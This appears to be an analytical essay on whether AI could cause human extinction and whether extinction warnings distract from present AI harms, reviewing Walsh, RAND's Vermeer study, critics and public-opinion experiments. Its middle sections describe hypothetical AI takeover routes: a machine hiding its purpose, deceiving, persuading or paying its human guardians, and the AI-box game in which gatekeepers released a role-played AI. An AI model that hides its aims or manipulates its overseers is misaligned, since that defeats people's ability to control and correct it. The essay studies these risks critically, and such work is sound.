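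An AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into command systems, or by producing false intelligence that led a military into a terrible decision. Human and technical errors have nearly started such wars before. The networks that control nuclear weapons are supposed to have no connection to the internet, but Walsh doubts that this is enough. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm disabled Iranian centrifuges after someone carried it in on a USB drive.

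The last of the five scenarios, and the most probable in Walsh's view, is social breakdown caused by misinformation. He has good reason to call it the most likely to begin, because it needs no superintelligence and little agency. It is less clear how it would lead to extinction, since some people have survived every past collapse of a society. Walsh's ranking therefore makes more sense for catastrophes in general than for human extinction.

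People can also cause most of these disasters on purpose. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, group the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans according to who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. Walsh's argument about wisdom addresses deliberate killing by humans only if a wise machine would refuse to assist them.

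A Lancet commission of 35 experts was concerned with such people. In October 2026 it ranked 17 threats to health, and named only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI as able to cause human extinction before 2100. The only route it considered for AI was biological weapons. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the commission thought both dangers unlikely. According to 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a Chinese news report, the commission estimated that by 2100 the misuse of AI could take away 10.4 billion years of healthy life, and that nuclear conflict could take away 9.35 billion and kill about 133 million people. These figures are too low to describe extinction, since eight billion people each losing 40 healthy years would lose 320 billion in total. The commission must have counted smaller disasters or allowed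 for the low odds of the largest ones.

### Intelligence and power

Walsh is right that intelligence is different from power. Many brilliant people have no influence, and a program that only answers questions cannot do physical work. His objection works against the usual version of the paperclip story, in which the machine achieves its goal quickly and without opposition.

But the obstacles he lists mostly stop someone who acts in the open and obeys the courts. A machine that expected protests would have a reason to hide its purpose until protests could no longer stop it. Intelligence can also produce power over time. Humans have more power than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are physically stronger. Walsh acknowledged in 2025 that intelligence had put us in charge of the planet.

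Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill us, expect a new superintelligence to work through humans at first. The Spectator recounts a game that Yudkowsky set up in 2002 to test whether an AI could persuade people to help it. A person played an AI locked in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper, by online chat, to let it out, with nothing of value to offer. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and at least two of them released it anyway. A few games with nothing real at stake are weak evidence of how people would behave when guarding a real AI. Still, the friction that Walsh relies on consists largely of people, such as planners, judges and bulldozer drivers, who can be persuaded, deceived or paid.

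A machine would not need to persuade anyone if its owners had already given it a budget and control of factories. Walsh's objection therefore depends on people withholding power from machines, and in 2025 he was troubled that companies were instead giving them power.

### What RAND's team found

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. He describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it by working through three threats, counting only the death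 of every human as extinction.

| Threat | Could AI use it to kill everyone? | The team's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs |
| Pandemic | Plausibly | Lethality could approach 100%, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
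| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with stronger greenhouse gases | People could survive ordinary warming by moving, even to the poles, while a few hundred megatons of the strongest gases would leave nowhere to live |

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about, but not impossible. This is weaker than the hypothesis, because he could not rule out two of the three threats. An AI would need four things: an objective of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapses. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse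 gases, improve pandemic monitoring and fund AI safety research.

The study supports Walsh on power, because three of the four requirements concern what a machine can do rather than how clever its plans are. The first requirement, that the machine have extinction as an objective, is questionable. Humans have wiped out many species without that objective, by taking their land or changing their climate, and the paperclip machine is dangerous for the same reason. An AI that ran heavy industry and did not need a cool planet could overheat it as a side effect.

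*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, makes another criticism, that an AI could take control without killing everyone, since conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that an AI that took control this way could then do whatever it liked with humanity, and would have no need to hurry. It is right that taking control is much easier than killing everyone. But the Dutch surrendered to an invading army that could occupy the country, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. The Observatory suggests that the AI could manipulate or hire people, though whether it could do so is again a question of power, and the Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative.

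### Whether only total extinction counts

RAND's team deliberately chose total extinction as its standard, and Walsh's book *God AI* applies a similar one. In a September 2026 review for The Point, Bill Browne calls the long chapter on existential threats the book's weakest. Walsh concentrates on things that could conceivably kill every human, such as theoretical cobalt bombs or a genetic bottleneck lasting hundreds of years. Browne objects that this neglects war, genocide, famine and disease, which could kill billions of people without ending the species. Walsh himself found the lessons from past extinctions "disappointingly modest".

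The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a serious argument for treating extinction separately, beyond the fact that nobody recovers from it. He argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents all future generations. The extinction statement also names only extinction, so critics are entitled to take its signatories at their word.

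The standard is far too lenient, though, as a test of whether AI is safe enough. Vermeer calculates that a disease with a lethality of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, so humanity would pass the test even after such a disease. Walsh's point about COVID-19 has the same weakness, because 1% of humanity is about 80 million people.

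Many of those who worry about AI are concerned about more than extinction, and the wider term existential risk also covers a permanent loss of control. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026, expects that without better alignment we would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and that "most people could die", Axios reports. Walsh's February essay includes an older example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1970 that if computers got control we might never get it back, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Minsky's scenario doesn't require anyone to die, so the biology of viruses and the number of warheads have no bearing on it.

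## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Someone who expects AI to take control one day can still think its present harms matter more. In 2017, Walsh told The Guardian that superintelligence worried him less than the "stupid AI" already in people's cars and phones. He gave similar advice to chief information officers at a conference in Sydney. CIO's *Don’t worry about existential threat AI might pose*, an undated article probably from the late 2010s, quotes him as saying there were "far more pressing problems facing the planet", such as climate change, to deal with first. He thought then that machines with the full range of human abilities were 50 or 100 years away, if anyone could build them at all, so putting off the threat seemed to carry little risk. Delay seems riskier now that he has moved his date to 2042, since few people expect to have dealt with climate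 change by then.

The problems he names first have changed too. In his Big Issue article, from the end of 2025 or 2026, he listed the AI bubble bursting, the impact on jobs, and "the corrosive effect of AI deepfakes". In his speech to the National Press Club in February 2026, according to ACS's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*, he was angry about scams, the use of copyrighted work to train AI, lost jobs and the effects of chatbots on mental health. He spoke about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide and whose parents are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in his death. He also cited internal Meta documents that, UNSW reports, attributed 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, more than US$16 billion, to scam advertisements and banned goods.

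Walsh says in these statements that other problems matter more, but he never says that extinction warnings cause people to neglect present harms. He comes closer in his old complaint that people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about the AI in use, though even there he doesn't say that one worry displaces the other. In a 2026 speech on why Australia was failing to regulate AI, he blamed a debate "dominated by Big Tech" and politicians who had dropped their plans for AI laws. That speech would have been a natural place to blame extinction warnings as well, if he thought they were a large part of the problem.

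### Distraction, priority and profit

Other critics went further in 2023, often arguing together that the warnings reduce attention to present harms, that present harms deserve priority, and that AI companies profit from the warnings. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Present harms might deserve priority even if the warnings have distracted no one from them, and a company might profit from a warning that is correct.

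*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the clearest account of how distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Rules written with superintelligence in mind might also conflict with other goals. For example, restricting the open release of AI models could make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but could also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent.

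Whether extinction warnings take more attention from present AI harms than they bring to them is an empirical question. Attention is limited, so the warnings must displace something, but that might be news about tax policy or football rather than another AI problem. The warnings might also get politicians interested in AI, who would then learn about biased software and deepfakes. Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI could draw policymakers' attention to safety.

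Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued mainly for giving present harms priority in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the extinction statement came out. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centers at once. If the signatories thought, as most probably did, that runaway AI was still some way off and needed an unforeseeable scientific advance, then harms that people can reduce now should come first. Maria Liakata, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that extinction risk should be discussed and mitigated, but she considered other risks more severe and immediate. One can hold her view without thinking that extinction warnings have drawn attention from those other risks.

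Lazar and colleagues' case was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because it depends on how far off the danger is. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) still put present harms first, partly because research funding was limited, and it cited evidence that progress had slowed. Progress has since sped up, and anyone who accepts odds like Evan Hubinger's, more than 10% within a decade, can't treat extinction as a problem for later.

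Researchers disagree about how much the odds matter. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to an editorial in Nature, defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Their comparison works against someone who would give up anything to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but it has little force against Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%.

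The claim about profit was central to Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that presenting AI as all-powerful encourages countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also complained that company executives and technologists were dominating the conversation. Lazar and colleagues suspected the industry signatories of proposing rules that would cement their own power. Walsh (2025), in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, made the point more mildly, writing that Sam Altman "has a lot to gain" from promoting what OpenAI's systems can do. But he doesn't seem to think hype fully explains the warnings, since he added that leaders in other fields that are changing the world don't issue them, and that worries about AI are older than the race to build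 it.

Companies can also profit from the opposite message. In *Big tech has distracted world from existential risk of AI* (2024), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute says industry lobbying has moved international talks away from catastrophic risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention. Agüera y Arcas, who helped write the article on limited attention, is a vice president at Google. Profit motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show whether extinction is likely or whether anyone is distracted.

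### The volunteers' reply and the formal argument

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures, heard one objection more than any other, that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they answered that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They describe a program meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The other cause is competition with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, and its false accusations of fraud pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

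Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI labs, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social impact. Walsh, who already saw value alignment as a present problem in 2017, could accept most of this. However, monitoring very large computing clusters could reveal an attempt to build superintelligence but would probably have missed the Dutch system, which is unlikely to have needed such a cluster. Brauner and Chan admit that work on extinction risk sometimes differs from work on present harms. Because the two problems share causes, one policy can address both, but legislators may not choose it.

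Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the distraction argument into explicit premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies frame public discussion around future risks.
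- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. AI executives already had money and influence, and executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

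These replies vary in strength. The comparison with tobacco is weak, because a warning that cigarettes might one day kill everyone wouldn't make them more attractive, whereas a warning about AI also advertises how powerful it may become. Newsom's veto shows that fear of catastrophe didn't decide the outcome, but legislators had still spent time on the bill. The four effects also leave out the simplest mechanism, limited attention. Swoboda and colleagues discuss it only when they reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, and they concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute.

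### Three experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

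The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

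| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Estimated effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 3,000 people in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May 2024, 3,000 people in the US and UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024, 4,800 people in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
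| June 2024 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June 2024 | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates, from May, points toward distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The June estimate's margin of error runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as May's. The only clear increase comes from February, when the question about capability mixed up likelihood and impact, as Hoes and Gilardi later realized. The headlines therefore had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

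This is good evidence against the idea that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. But by 2024 many participants, including some in the control group, must already have come across such warnings, so the experiments measure the effect of a few more headlines rather than a year of news coverage. People can also report more worry about everything on a rating scale, while a parliament that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings in the first two experiments, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings.

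*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That overstates the result, although the paper's title makes the same unqualified claim and Hoes repeated it when she announced the study. She was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is also more careful, treating the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaving open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

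Extinction warnings may also disadvantage the people who issue them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, a campaigner who wants strict rules for AI might do better to talk about the harms on Walsh's list, even if extinction worries them most.

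### What governments and funders did

Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence about institutions partly from a 2023 analysis that compared attention to present harms before and after that spring's warnings. Its author works in AI governance, is closer to the side that worries about extinction, and considers each piece of the evidence weak by itself.

Grants announced after the warnings count against the distraction claim. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no deadline. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, however, so some of these decisions may have been under way before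 the warnings. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline.

Google searches give a more mixed picture. A statistical model estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organizations connected with present harms, and for ten of them the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and with slightly fewer for copyright and "AI ethics", though actual searches for the last two rose after the warnings. The model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and present harms, which its author admits is unrealistic. Critics focused on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before the warnings, but ChatGPT was making everyone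 who wrote about AI better known.

The comparison with environmentalism is even less conclusive. Air pollution and climate change have some of the same causes, and air pollution's share of deaths has fallen in richer countries over the past three decades while climate change became the larger public issue. That share might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

Policy is the closest thing to a direct test. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy in the months after the extinction statement, though introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one. The European Union's AI Act, which Walsh praised in February 2025, regulates facial recognition and social credit scoring. But the European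 Commission had proposed it in 2021, so it is weak evidence of what the warnings changed.

The best example of distraction is Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if those governments do their part, but Walsh says the Australian government has not.
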